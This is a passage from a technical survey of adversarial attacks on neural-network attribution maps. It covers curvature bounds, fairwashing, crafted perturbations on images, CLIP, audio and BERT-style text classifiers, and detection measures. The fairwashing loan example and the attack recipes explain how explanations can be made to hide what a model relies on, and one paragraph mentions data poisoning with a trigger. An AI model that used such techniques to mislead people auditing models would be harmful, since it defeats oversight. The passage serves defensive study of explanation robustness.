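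For instance, let each unit read one half of a 224 by 224 colour image, with equal weights that form a vector of Euclidean length 1, and let the output be $\sigma(u_1) + \sigma(u_2)$. The original image has $u_1 = 4$ and $u_2 = 0$. The first unit is nearly saturated, so its half of the image has only 7% of the total gradient. Changing each number in that half by 0.01 lowers $u_1$ to 1.26. Changes of about 0.003 in the other half raise $u_2$ to 0.86, which restores the output to its original value of 1.48. The first half now has 45% of the total gradient.

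### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes only where an input crosses from one linear piece into another. In Example B, the slope jumped from 0 to 5 as $b$ crossed such a threshold. The first-order rule does not capture these jumps. The network's Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the rule would imply that the gradient never changes.

To apply the Hessian argument anyway, one can replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus function:

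$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta u}\big).$$

The slope of the softplus function rises from 0 to 1, like that of a ReLU, but gradually. Its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$, and its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about $4.4/\beta$, which is 0.044 for $\beta = 100$ and 4.4 for $\beta = 1$. A large $\beta$ therefore gives nearly the original ReLU network, with very high curvature where the ReLUs had kinks.

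Kinks seem to be so common near ordinary images that even random noise crosses enough of them to reorder the scores. Random noise has almost no effect in the one-unit model, but when Ghorbani and Abid randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

### The curvature theorem

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, studied attacks that keep the model's output constant. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there.

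Their theorem makes this precise for networks with softplus units. Let $p$ be the original input, $p_0$ a crafted input on the same surface, and $n = \nabla S / \|\nabla S\|$ the gradient rescaled to length 1. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C \, d_g(p, p_0).$$

The left side measures how far the gradient has turned. Since rescaling doesn't affect shares, it captures share inflation and changes in rank.

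The factor $|\lambda_{\max}|$ is the largest curvature of the surface near $p$, meaning the fastest rate at which $n$ turns along the surface. A flat surface has curvature 0 and a sphere of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$. In the proof, the curvature is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. For the same Hessian, a short gradient therefore turns further than a long one, so inputs where the network is nearly saturated, and the gradient is short, are easier to attack. This is why the theorem assumes that the gradient's length stays above some minimum.

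The distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest route from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface. If the surface folds back on itself, two inputs can be very close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. The bound then allows a tiny perturbation to change the map a lot.

In the last expression, $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus units, and $C$ depends on the network's weights and the minimum gradient length. Dombrowski and colleagues use the factor $\beta$ to argue that smoothing offers protection. As $\beta$ grows, the softplus units approach ReLUs and the bound goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a ReLU network.

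Even with a small $\beta$, the bound is far too loose to use for a particular image. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, but $C$ contains products of the sizes of all the weight matrices, most of them squared. If 16 layers each had a weight matrix of size 2, one of these products alone would be $2^{32}$, over four billion. The theorem is still useful for identifying what makes a map easy to manipulate.

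The theorem also leaves the size of the gradient unbounded, because it bounds only changes in direction. For example, the output $b\,(1 + a^2)$ is 0 along the line $b = 0$, and the gradient there always points in the direction of $b$, so the curvature is zero. But the slope with respect to $b$ doubles from 1 to 2 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, so the raw gradient is inflated while the output stays constant.

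How curved a network is depends partly on how it was trained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proves, under idealised assumptions, that training with a larger learning rate lowers the Hessian's largest eigenvalue on average. The result doesn't carry over to maps built from a transformer's attention weights. For those maps, the limit on how far the scores can move depends on how concentrated the attention can become, and larger learning rates can make them easier to manipulate.

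### Directions that the data leave open

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a trained network's gradients are easy to change because the training data constrain them in only some directions. Real images occupy only a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes how the output changes along this surface, but not the slopes at right angles to it, because no real input moves that way. For images, most directions are at right angles to the surface, so these unconstrained slopes can dominate the gradient.

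Their simplest example is a bank whose loan model has a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ equals zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the class score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the gradient has fallen from 90% to 0.06%, although the model discriminates exactly as before. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline doesn't help much. For an applicant with gender and income both equal to 1, it gives scores of 0.9, 400.1 and −400, so gender's share is still only about 0.1%.

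Anders and colleagues generalise this to curved surfaces and arbitrary classifiers. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface in a space of $d$ features, then for any target map there is another classifier that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradient is close to that map. The mean squared error is at most $k/d$ when all scores are scaled to between −½ and ½. If images of 150,528 numbers varied in 1,500 independent ways, $k/d$ would be about 1%, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per score.

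The bank in this example changes the model rather than the inputs. An attacker who controls only the input can't change the model, but an honestly trained network also has unconstrained slopes. A perturbation that moves an image slightly off the data surface takes it to a place where no training example has shaped the gradient.

The argument doesn't prove that the gradient is different there. The bank's class score is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and changing an applicant's data could not inflate gradient saliency. (It could easily change the decision, since raising the taxes by 0.01 lowers the class score by 10.) An attack on gradient saliency through the input also needs the class score to have curvature or kinks.

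### Is there a ceiling?

There is a limit to how much an input perturbation can change the gradient saliency map of a fixed ReLU network. A network with $N$ ReLU units has at most $2^N$ combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination produces one gradient. The network therefore has finitely many gradients, so the slope for any given feature has a largest value. Sarpong and Commey write that a small perturbation of the input to a ReLU network can change the attribution map by an amount $C$ that "can be made arbitrarily large", which is wrong for gradient saliency on a fixed network.

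The proof by Dombrowski and colleagues contains an explicit ceiling:

$$\|\nabla S(x)\| \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|_F,$$

where $W^{(l)}$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It doesn't depend on $\beta$, and it holds for ReLU networks as well, because neither kind of unit ever has a slope above 1. No perturbation can change the gradient by more than twice this product. If the inputs have a limited range, as pixels do, gradient times input and integrated gradients have ceilings too, since they multiply slopes by limited distances.

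Sarpong and Commey's statement would be correct if one could choose the network after choosing $C$. Replacing the 5 in Example B with a million gives a jump of a million, and the output stays almost constant if the step past the kink is small enough. Sarpong and Commey offer the statement as a summary of Ghorbani and Abid and of Dombrowski and colleagues, and don't prove it themselves. Both of those papers normalise their maps before comparing them, so their experiments don't measure changes in size. When Dombrowski and colleagues write that one can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily", they mean that the attacker can choose the pattern.

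The factor by which a score can grow has no general upper limit. In Example B, the score grows from zero. In the one-unit sigmoid model, $g'$ can't exceed ¼, which it reaches at $u = 0$. A score can therefore grow by a factor of up to 14 if the input starts at $u = 4$, and about 5,500 if it starts at $u = 10$. With 150,528 features of equal weight, changing each feature by 0.026 is enough to move $u$ from 10 to 0. The attacker has to stop just short of $u = 0$ to keep the class. The most confident predictions leave the most room for raw inflation because their gradients start out smallest.

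The ceiling is no help in detecting an attack, because no input, crafted or clean, can produce a score above it.

### Do fragile predictions and fragile scores go together?

A model can have robust predictions without robust saliency scores, or the reverse. A linear model's gradient saliency is the same for every input, but if the model has many features, a tiny coordinated change to them can flip its prediction. If a model's output is constant except for a fast, shallow ripple, a small change to the input hardly moves the output but can change its slope sharply. The two kinds of robustness may still go together in the networks people train.

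Ghorbani and Abid compared the direction in which a small perturbation changes the scores most with the direction in which it changes the output most. In the one-unit model, the two directions are the same. They then analysed a two-layer network whose hidden units have weight vectors at right angles to each other. There, the gradient changes fastest along the weight vector of one particular unit, while the output changes fastest along a combination of all the units' weight vectors. If 100 units contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between the two directions is 84 degrees.

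They also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described the two directions as orthogonal. However, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The result is evidence that the map's fragility and the prediction's fragility are largely unrelated, which is enough for an attacker who wants to change the map without disturbing the prediction.

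Tang and colleagues argue that the stability of a network's importance maps is connected to how well adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) works. The gradient is also the direction in which a simple one-step attack on the prediction moves the input. If the gradient changes direction sharply near an image, such attacks may succeed in many directions, and adversarial training has more directions to cover. In their experiments on two datasets of small greyscale images, adversarial training worked better on networks that they had first fine-tuned to have stable maps.

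*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks with robust predictions have more interpretable saliency maps, in which structures from the image reappear. But a map can resemble the image and still be easy to change. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) argues that models that rely on stable, interpretable features are harder to fool, and that robust models give more reliable explanations.

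Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested whether protecting a network's predictions from attack also protects its importance maps. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing protection for the predictions, which raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 35%. Then they attacked the maps, trying to make one image's map match another's. The attack closed 40% of the squared distance between the maps without protection and 38% with the most protection, so the protection made hardly any difference. The distance that remained did rise from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of $10^{-7}$), but the maps of the protected networks were also further apart to begin with, at 18.6 instead of 10.4.

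In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added to adversarial training either a penalty or a reward for changes in the maps under random noise. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack stayed at about 35% in every version, but the remaining distance was 1.3 with the penalty, 6.9 with neither and 7.6 with the reward. They conclude that robust predictions and robust maps are not strongly correlated. As they acknowledge, the starting distances again account for most of the contrast. The attack closed 64% of the starting distance with the penalty, 59% with neither and 60% with the reward, so the three networks were about equally vulnerable by this measure.

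Their results for a larger network on handwritten digits support the conclusion better. Accuracy under attack was between 92% and 95% in all three versions. The attack closed 36% of the distance in the version with the penalty, which was trained to keep its maps steady under random noise, compared with 15% in the version with neither the penalty nor the reward and 12% in the version with the reward.

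On three image datasets, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps steadier under random noise but worsened a second measure, the change in the map divided by the change in the class scores. For gradient saliency on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. They interpret this as a trade-off, but it could also be a side effect of the measure. Adversarial training makes the class scores move less, which raises the ratio even if the maps are just as stable. Neither measure involves an attacker who targets the map.

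## How the perturbations are computed and what they achieve

An attacker who has the model's weights can treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a quantity $D$ that measures success, such as the share of the total score that falls in one part of an image, and looks for the perturbation that makes it as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged predicted class.}$$

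Published attacks differ mainly in the choice of $D$ and in what the attacker has to know.

### Lowering, moving and raising shares

Ghorbani and Abid solve this problem in many small steps. At each step they compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels, shift every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises $D$, and then bring any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Their step size was 0.5, so with $\varepsilon = 8$ brightness levels (out of 255), a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after 16 steps. They ran 300 steps, and the predicted class did not affect any of them. From the resulting images, they kept the one with the largest $D$ that the network still assigned to the original class.

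They tried three versions of $D$. With $p_i$ for the share of feature $i$ in the total absolute score, these are:

- $-\sum_{i \in B} p_i(x + \delta)$, where $B$ contains the $k$ features that scored highest on the original image (the top-$k$ attack);
- $\|C(x + \delta) - C(x)\|_2$, where $C$ is the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by share (the mass-centre attack);
- $\sum_{i \in A} p_i(x + \delta)$, where $A$ is a region of the attacker's choice (the targeted attack).

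Only the targeted attack inflates scores that the attacker has chosen. The top-$k$ attack also causes share inflation, because shares add up to 1 and other features must gain whatever the top features lose, but the attacker doesn't choose which features gain. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, in whichever direction is easiest.

Ghorbani and Abid tested the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images with the network SqueezeNet. They attacked gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. As a control, they used the random shifts of 8 levels described earlier, which alone reduced the overlap in the top 1,000 pixels to less than 30%. That is far above chance, since two unrelated maps of 224 by 224 pixels would share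 about 2% of their top 1,000. The random shifts only reshuffled scores locally and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a low overlap is weak evidence that a map would look different to a viewer.

The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap much further than noise did, and by similar amounts. To the eye, the mass-centre attack changed the maps most. Integrated gradients, which held up best, also takes much more computation to attack. Each map was approximated with 100 gradients, so 300 steps take 30,000 gradient computations per image instead of 300.

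Ghorbani and Abid give only examples of the targeted attack, not an average result, because the attack needs a target region for each image. In one example, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck, and a perturbation of at most 8 levels moves the focus of all three kinds of map to a cloud above the truck. They could have drawn the regions at random and reported the regions' average share of the total importance before and after the attack. That would measure inflation directly, but none of the later studies described below reports it either.

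### A smooth substitute for ReLU

Each step of such an attack requires the gradient of $D$, and $D$ depends on attribution scores that are themselves gradients. The attacker therefore has to differentiate the network twice. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the attacker can't use them to choose how to change the input.

Example B shows the problem and the usual solution. Its output is $2a + 5\max(0, b - 1)$, and at $b = 0.99$ the slope for $b$ is 0. Moving $b$ by a tiny amount in either direction leaves the slope at 0, although the kink is only 0.01 away. If the attacker replaces the ReLU with a softplus of sharpness $\beta$, the slope becomes

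$$5\,\sigma\big(\beta(b - 1)\big).$$

With $\beta = 100$, this slope is 1.34 at $b = 0.99$ and rises at a rate of 98 per unit of $b$, so the search now moves toward larger $b$. A step of 0.02 takes $b$ past the kink to 1.01, where the slope in the original network is 5.

A sharper substitute resembles the real network more closely but gives a weaker signal. With $\beta = 1000$, the rate at $b = 0.99$ drops from 98 to 0.2, because the softplus is almost flat there. With $\beta = 10$, the rate is 12, and the search may exploit curvature that the real network doesn't have. Ghorbani and Abid, and Dombrowski and colleagues, therefore use the softplus network only for the search and test the finished image on the ReLU network.

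For gradient times input and integrated gradients, part of the derivative survives even without a substitute, because these methods don't use the slopes alone.

### Copying an arbitrary map

Dombrowski and colleagues gave the attacker full control over the pattern. They choose a target map $h^t$ and minimise

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the attribution map, $g$ the network's full list of outputs, and $\gamma$ a weight that balances the two terms. The target need not have anything to do with the image. One of theirs consists of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

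For each of six attribution methods, the attack ran for a few thousand steps on 100 ImageNet images with the network VGG-16. The target was always the map of another randomly chosen image, so a picture of a dog, for instance, could be made to produce the map of a cat. No image changed class, and the median distance between the outputs before and after was about 0.001. Keeping the output nearly constant is a stricter condition than keeping the label, and it rules out the kind of raw inflation in Example A, where the output had to fall for the slopes to rise. The paper reports comparable results for three other networks and for CIFAR-10.

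The loss contains no term for the size of the perturbation. Dombrowski and colleagues instead compared the original and crafted images afterwards and found them very similar. They measured success by the similarity between the crafted map and the target map. Copying the target raises scores wherever it is higher than the original map, so the attack can inflate the scores of chosen features, but they don't report how much any score rose.

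These attacks date from 2017 to 2019, and researchers still use them to test new attribution methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) runs an attack in the style of Ghorbani and Abid that maximises the dissimilarity between the two maps. The attack adds a penalty when the prediction gets close to changing, and restarts from several points because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution.

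### A wrong class with a chosen map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, introduced a dual attack called ADV². Its motivation is that people may use attribution maps to catch misclassified inputs, since an ordinary adversarial example often has a visibly odd map. ADV² minimises

$$-\log f_{c_t}(x) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - m_t\|_2^2$$

within a limit on the change per pixel. Here $f_{c_t}$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants, $g$ is the attribution map and $m_t$ the map the attacker wants.

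For gradient saliency, Zhang and colleagues got around the zero second derivatives by replacing the ReLU's slope with a smooth approximation. They found that this worked much better than the sigmoid, which is the slope of a softplus with $\beta = 1$ and differs from the ReLU's slope over a much wider range. Once the probability of the wrong class reaches 1, the first term has no gradient and the search stalls, so they aimed for a probability slightly below 1. They also ran 400 steps of an ordinary attack on the prediction before they started to control the map.

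ADV² was tested on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of two networks, with four attribution methods: gradient saliency; CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM; MASK, which searches for the parts of an image that the prediction depends on; and RTS, which trains a separate network to predict the map. When the target was the original image's map, the attack achieved the wrong class in 96% to 100% of cases, and its maps were much closer to the originals than those of ordinary adversarial examples. This advantage was smallest for gradient saliency. Here the attacker tries to keep the scores unchanged rather than inflate them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) treats such explanation-preserving attacks as a separate type, alongside prediction-preserving and dual attacks.

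Zhang and colleagues also tried targets that had nothing to do with the image. They drew a rectangle or circle at a random place and asked for a map equal to 1 inside it and 0 outside. The attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases, but this figure only counts whether the network predicted the wrong class. How well the maps matched is a separate result, the average difference per pixel between the crafted map and each of the other two:

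| Method | Distance to original map | Distance to target | Part of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 | 91–93% |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 | 83–88% |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 | 44–74% |
| Gradient saliency | 0.16 | 0.10 | 62% at most |

The last column follows from the triangle inequality. For CAM, the original map and the target must have been between 0.46 and 0.54 apart, so a remaining distance of 0.04 means that the attack removed over nine tenths of the distance. For gradient saliency, the starting distance could have been anything from 0.06 to 0.26, so these numbers are not enough to show that the attack brought the map closer to the target. The sample images do show a resemblance, but gradient saliency was still the hardest method to control in this experiment.

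Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because the attack on the prediction already relies on the gradient, which makes the gradient hard to control as well. They support this with a proof for integrated gradients. By completeness, if an attack raises one output by some amount, the scores for that output must change by at least that amount in total, so an attack that produces a confident wrong answer must also change the map.

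However, the proof applies to a single fixed output, while a system usually displays the map for whichever class it predicts. That map explains the original class before the attack and the new class afterwards. If each class's probability is near 1 when the model predicts that class and near 0 at the baseline input, the two maps have almost the same total, and completeness no longer forces them to differ. Comparing the displayed maps before and after a dual attack also doesn't measure inflation as defined here, because the output being explained has changed.

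Noppel's thesis combines two kinds of attack. The attacker first poisons the training data so that a certain pattern triggers a wrong prediction, and later perturbs each input to forge a suitable explanation. This requires access to the training data as well as control of the input.

### An attack without gradients

The attacks so far need the weights, or at least gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, presented an attack that needs only the model's predictions, its published explanations and a collection of other images. It takes a single step and works as follows:

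1. Classify the image and note the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability.
2. From a collection of images of that class, pick the one that the model classifies most confidently.
3. Request the attribution map of this second image and select a fraction $k$ of its features, those with the highest positive scores.
4. At those positions, blend the two images, with weight $1 - \alpha$ for the original and $\alpha$ for the other. Leave the rest of the original as it was.

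For a picture of a dog that the model ranks as "cat" second, the attacker might faintly mix in the most important pixels of a cat picture. The attacker expects cat features to disturb the explanation most because "cat" is already the model's second choice. On CIFAR-10, images from the second-ranked class worked at least as well as images from any other class.

Pesce and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and of $k$ from 1% to 80%. At $\alpha = 0.03$, each pixel value can change by at most 3% of its range, or just under 8 brightness levels, which is about the limit Ghorbani and Abid used. At 0.15, it can change by up to 38 levels, and Pesce and colleagues describe the upper end of their range as quite visible.

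The study measures the effect as the sum of the absolute changes in all scores, divided by the sum of the original scores. This ratio is a poor measure of inflation because it is 100% both when every score doubles, which leaves each score's share of the total unchanged, and when every score drops to zero. The attacker cannot control where the scores go, and the study doesn't check whether the scores of the altered pixels rise.

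The attack also does not always outperform random noise. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms Gaussian noise at equal $\alpha$, and this holds for the vision transformer ViT-B16. For the older network ResNet-18, it holds for gradient saliency, but with the other two attribution methods noise did better at the smallest $k$, where the attack is hardest to see. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and $k = 1\%$, noise changed integrated gradients by 17.5%, compared with 14.0% for the attack. Noise changed DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many baseline inputs, by 15.1%, compared with 11.5% for the attack.

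Using the same $\alpha$ also doesn't make the attack and noise directly comparable, because at the same settings the attack disturbs the model's confidence more and leaves the image slightly less similar to the original. The table below shows results for $k = 20\%$, with the average change in confidence, in percentage points, in brackets. The last column gives results for noise strong enough to disturb the confidence about as much as the attack.

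| Network and method | Attack, $\alpha = 0.03$ | Noise, $\alpha = 0.03$ | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient saliency | 56.4% (1.47) | 45.7% (0.62) | 58.3% (1.30), $\alpha = 0.06$ |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 52.1% (1.41) | 45.6% (0.62) | 63.0% (1.31), $\alpha = 0.06$ |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% (1.45) | 41.9% (0.62) | 58.1% (1.30), $\alpha = 0.06$ |
| ViT-B16, gradient saliency | 57.7% (0.93) | 30.3% (0.29) | 60.9% (1.08), $\alpha = 0.09$ |
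| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 49.1% (1.50) | 17.8% (0.29) | 56.8% (1.42), $\alpha = 0.12$ |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% (1.44) | 41.1% (0.29) | 99.3% (1.42), $\alpha = 0.12$ |

In five of the six rows, the stronger noise changes the explanation more than the attack does and reduces confidence less. In the remaining row, for ViT-B16 and gradient saliency, the two are about even. Stronger noise is easier to see, so the attack may still have an advantage where visibility matters more than confidence. But an attacker who only wants to spoil a map, in whatever way, gains little from collecting the predictions and explanations that this method requires. The experiment is better evidence that maps are fragile than that an attacker without gradients can steer them.

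### Vision-language models

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with those of candidate texts such as "bench" or "ground". The paper's maps use the same kind of comparison on a grid of 7 by 7 patches, scoring each patch by the similarity between its vector and that of a text. Because these scores are not gradient-based, the attacker needs to differentiate only once, and the problem with ReLU's second derivative doesn't come up.

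Their attack, X-Shift, pushes patches towards a text of the attacker's choice. With $s_i$ for the similarity between patch $i$ and that text, the main term of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} s_i \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{P - K} \sum_{i \notin \text{top } K} s_i,$$

where $P$ is the number of patches and $\alpha$ is a weight. Minimising it raises the $K$ highest similarities and lowers the rest, so this is an attempt at inflation proper. Further terms keep the predicted class and make the map more concentrated. The attack also restricts the perturbation to a limited number of pixels.

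Babadi and Karimipour call this a grey-box attack and write that it requires no access to the model's parameters. But each step follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which an attacker normally computes by backpropagating through the model. This is possible for CLIP, whose weights are public. Against a model behind a closed service, the attacker would have to craft the image on another model and hope that it still works. The attack was weaker when transferred this way in Babadi and Karimipour's tests, where images crafted on one version of CLIP kept 44% to 58% overlap in the top patches when used against that version and 59% to 86% when used against another.

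Overlap here is the number of patches in both top sets divided by the number in either, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Across three versions of CLIP, the values were 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the top patches stayed in the top set, and 0.87 means 93%. The maps changed, but most of the top patches stayed the same, which falls far short of the paper's conclusion that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". There is also no comparison with random noise, though Ghorbani and Abid's result makes one important.

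Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, as evidence that the predictions are stable. However, in a separate comparison they ran ordinary attacks on CLIP's predictions, and some flipped the predicted class without changing any probability by more than 0.0014. CLIP's probabilities, as they compute them, are apparently so close together that a tiny change can reorder them, so the 0.004 figure doesn't show that the predicted class stayed the same. The comparison does list X-Shift as keeping the class, but it covers only two cases, an airplane and a cat.

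In those two cases, X-Shift changed no pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255, while the ordinary attacks could change a pixel by up to 128. The ordinary attacks moved the top patches even more than X-Shift, but they also changed the prediction. This supports the claim that changing the importance map without changing the predicted class requires a special attack, although a test with the same pixel limit for every attack would have been fairer.

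A last experiment removed parts of the loss to find out which ones matter. Overlap was 0.79 for the full attack, 0.82 for the explanation term alone, and 0.72 without the explanation term. By the paper's own definition, the lowest overlap is the largest shift, so the map moved most in the version that should have moved it least. The paper nevertheless describes 0.82 as the strongest shift. The average similarity to the attacker's text, which comes closest to measuring inflation, was 0.2406 with the full attack and 0.2364 without the explanation term. This difference of 0.004 may be real, but without a value for the unaltered image, one can't tell how large it is relative to the total effect.

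### Sound

*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies similar attacks to three models that detect AI-generated music, using 100 recordings and two kinds of map, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Including Grad-CAM is useful because Sarpong and Commey cite two studies for attacks on it, one by Ghorbani and Abid and one by Dombrowski and colleagues, but neither tested it.

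The main difficulty with sound is that a limit on the change per sample is a poor guide to what people will hear. A loud passage hides quiet noise at nearby frequencies that would be audible in silence. Kitłowski and colleagues therefore compute, for each recording, how loud a disturbance can be at each frequency before it becomes audible, and penalise only the part of the perturbation above that threshold. On a sound-quality scale from −0.5 to 4.5, the resulting recordings scored between 3.8 and 4.4, compared with about 2.8 for a standard attack that does not account for hearing. Dense rock and electronic music was easiest to attack, and sparse classical music with frequent silences was hardest.

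They also adapted X-Shift to push the scores into a chosen, irrelevant region of the recording's time and frequency range. This attack also inflates scores by design, but the published results don't give the region's share of the scores. Instead, they rank combinations of model and attack by the change in the importance map multiplied by the sound quality, so an attack can rank highly because it changes the map a lot or because the audio sounds clean. All three attacks require gradients.

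### Text

An attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, so attacks on text search through possible replacements instead of following a gradient. If five words in a 45-word text are replaced and each has 15 candidates, there are $15^5$, or about 760,000, combinations even when the five positions are fixed. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) avoids testing every combination by replacing one word at a time. Its algorithm, TextExplanationFooler, needs the model's outputs and attribution maps but not its gradients or weights.

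The attack first blanks out each word in turn and records how much the map changes. Then it goes through the words, starting with those that changed the map most, and looks up synonyms of the same part of speech. It tries each synonym, discards those that change the predicted class, and keeps the one that moves the map furthest from the original. It stops when it has replaced a set fraction of the words. In the example above, this takes 45 queries for the ranking and 75 for the replacements. For the fake-news articles tested, which average 919 words, the ranking alone takes over 900 queries, which a service might notice.

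The attack's success is measured by the correlation between the importance scores before and after the perturbation. This correlation fell on all five datasets and for every model tested, including BERT and other transformers. In one news item, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The correlation between the integrated gradients scores fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the topic "World" only fell from 99% to 97%.

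But Rumsfeld and Clinton are different people, and a reader would notice the swap. For text, the equivalent of a small $\varepsilon$ is a change that preserves the meaning, and choosing words with similar vectors doesn't guarantee that. A follow-up paper, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), criticises the earlier attack for this reason. The earlier algorithm had proposed changing "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key".

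The new algorithm, TransformerExplanationAttack, takes its candidates from a language model that fills in blanks, so they fit the context. It produced "hit the delete key", which means the same as the original. The correlation between the maps dropped to −0.05, compared with 0.6 for the "newspaper" version, while confidence fell only from 99% to 95% in both cases. The attack needs the same access as before, plus the language model.

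The follow-up also measures success differently, by dividing the change in the map by the change in meaning:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}),\, A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s},\, s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the original text, $\tilde{s}$ the altered one, $A$ the attribution map, $d$ a distance based on correlation, and $d_s$ a distance between the two texts. For "hit the delete key", $k$ is 30, and for "newspaper the delete key" it is 1.1. The ratio is correctly higher for the better attack, but it depends heavily on the denominator. A model that compares meanings gives the two altered sentences similarities of 0.98 and 0.8 to the original. A similarity of 0.96 instead of 0.98 would have halved $k$ for the better attack.

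A replacement word that fits the context can still be factually wrong. In a sports report, the new attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", although Ben is the Steelers' quarterback. The similarity score was 0.97, so it did not reflect an error that a football fan would notice.

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) also allows attackers to delete or misspell words. In its example, "happy" has a very high score in a sentence with positive sentiment. After the sentence is rephrased, "not" gets a negative score, even though the model's positive prediction depends heavily on that word.

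None of these text studies measures inflation. Correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so it stays at 1 if they all double. Replacing words also creates a problem that images don't have. Measuring inflation requires comparing the same feature's score in two inputs, but when "clinton" replaces "rumsfeld", the score at that position belongs to a different word. If it rises, the model may just respond more strongly to the new word. Only the scores of unchanged words can be compared directly, so an attacker who wants to inflate a particular word's score would have to change the words around it.

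## Detection by comparison with clean data

An operator can compare a suspect attribution map with the map of the original input to see how much each score has changed. The operator can also compare it with the maps of a population of trusted inputs, but this only shows whether the suspect map is unusual for this model, and a map can be unusual without any attack.

### Comparing with the original input

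Two common measures compare the order in which the two maps rank the features. Rank correlation uses all $n$ features. If feature $i$ moves by $d_i$ places and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

This is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is reversed. Top-$k$ overlap uses only the set $T_k$ of the $k$ highest-scoring features, and measures what fraction of them stay in the top $k$:

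$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(\tilde{x})|}{k}.$$

Suppose five features score 10, 8, 3, 2 and 1, and an attack raises the last score to 40. That feature moves up four places and the others each move down one. The squared moves add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 0. The top-2 overlap is ½.

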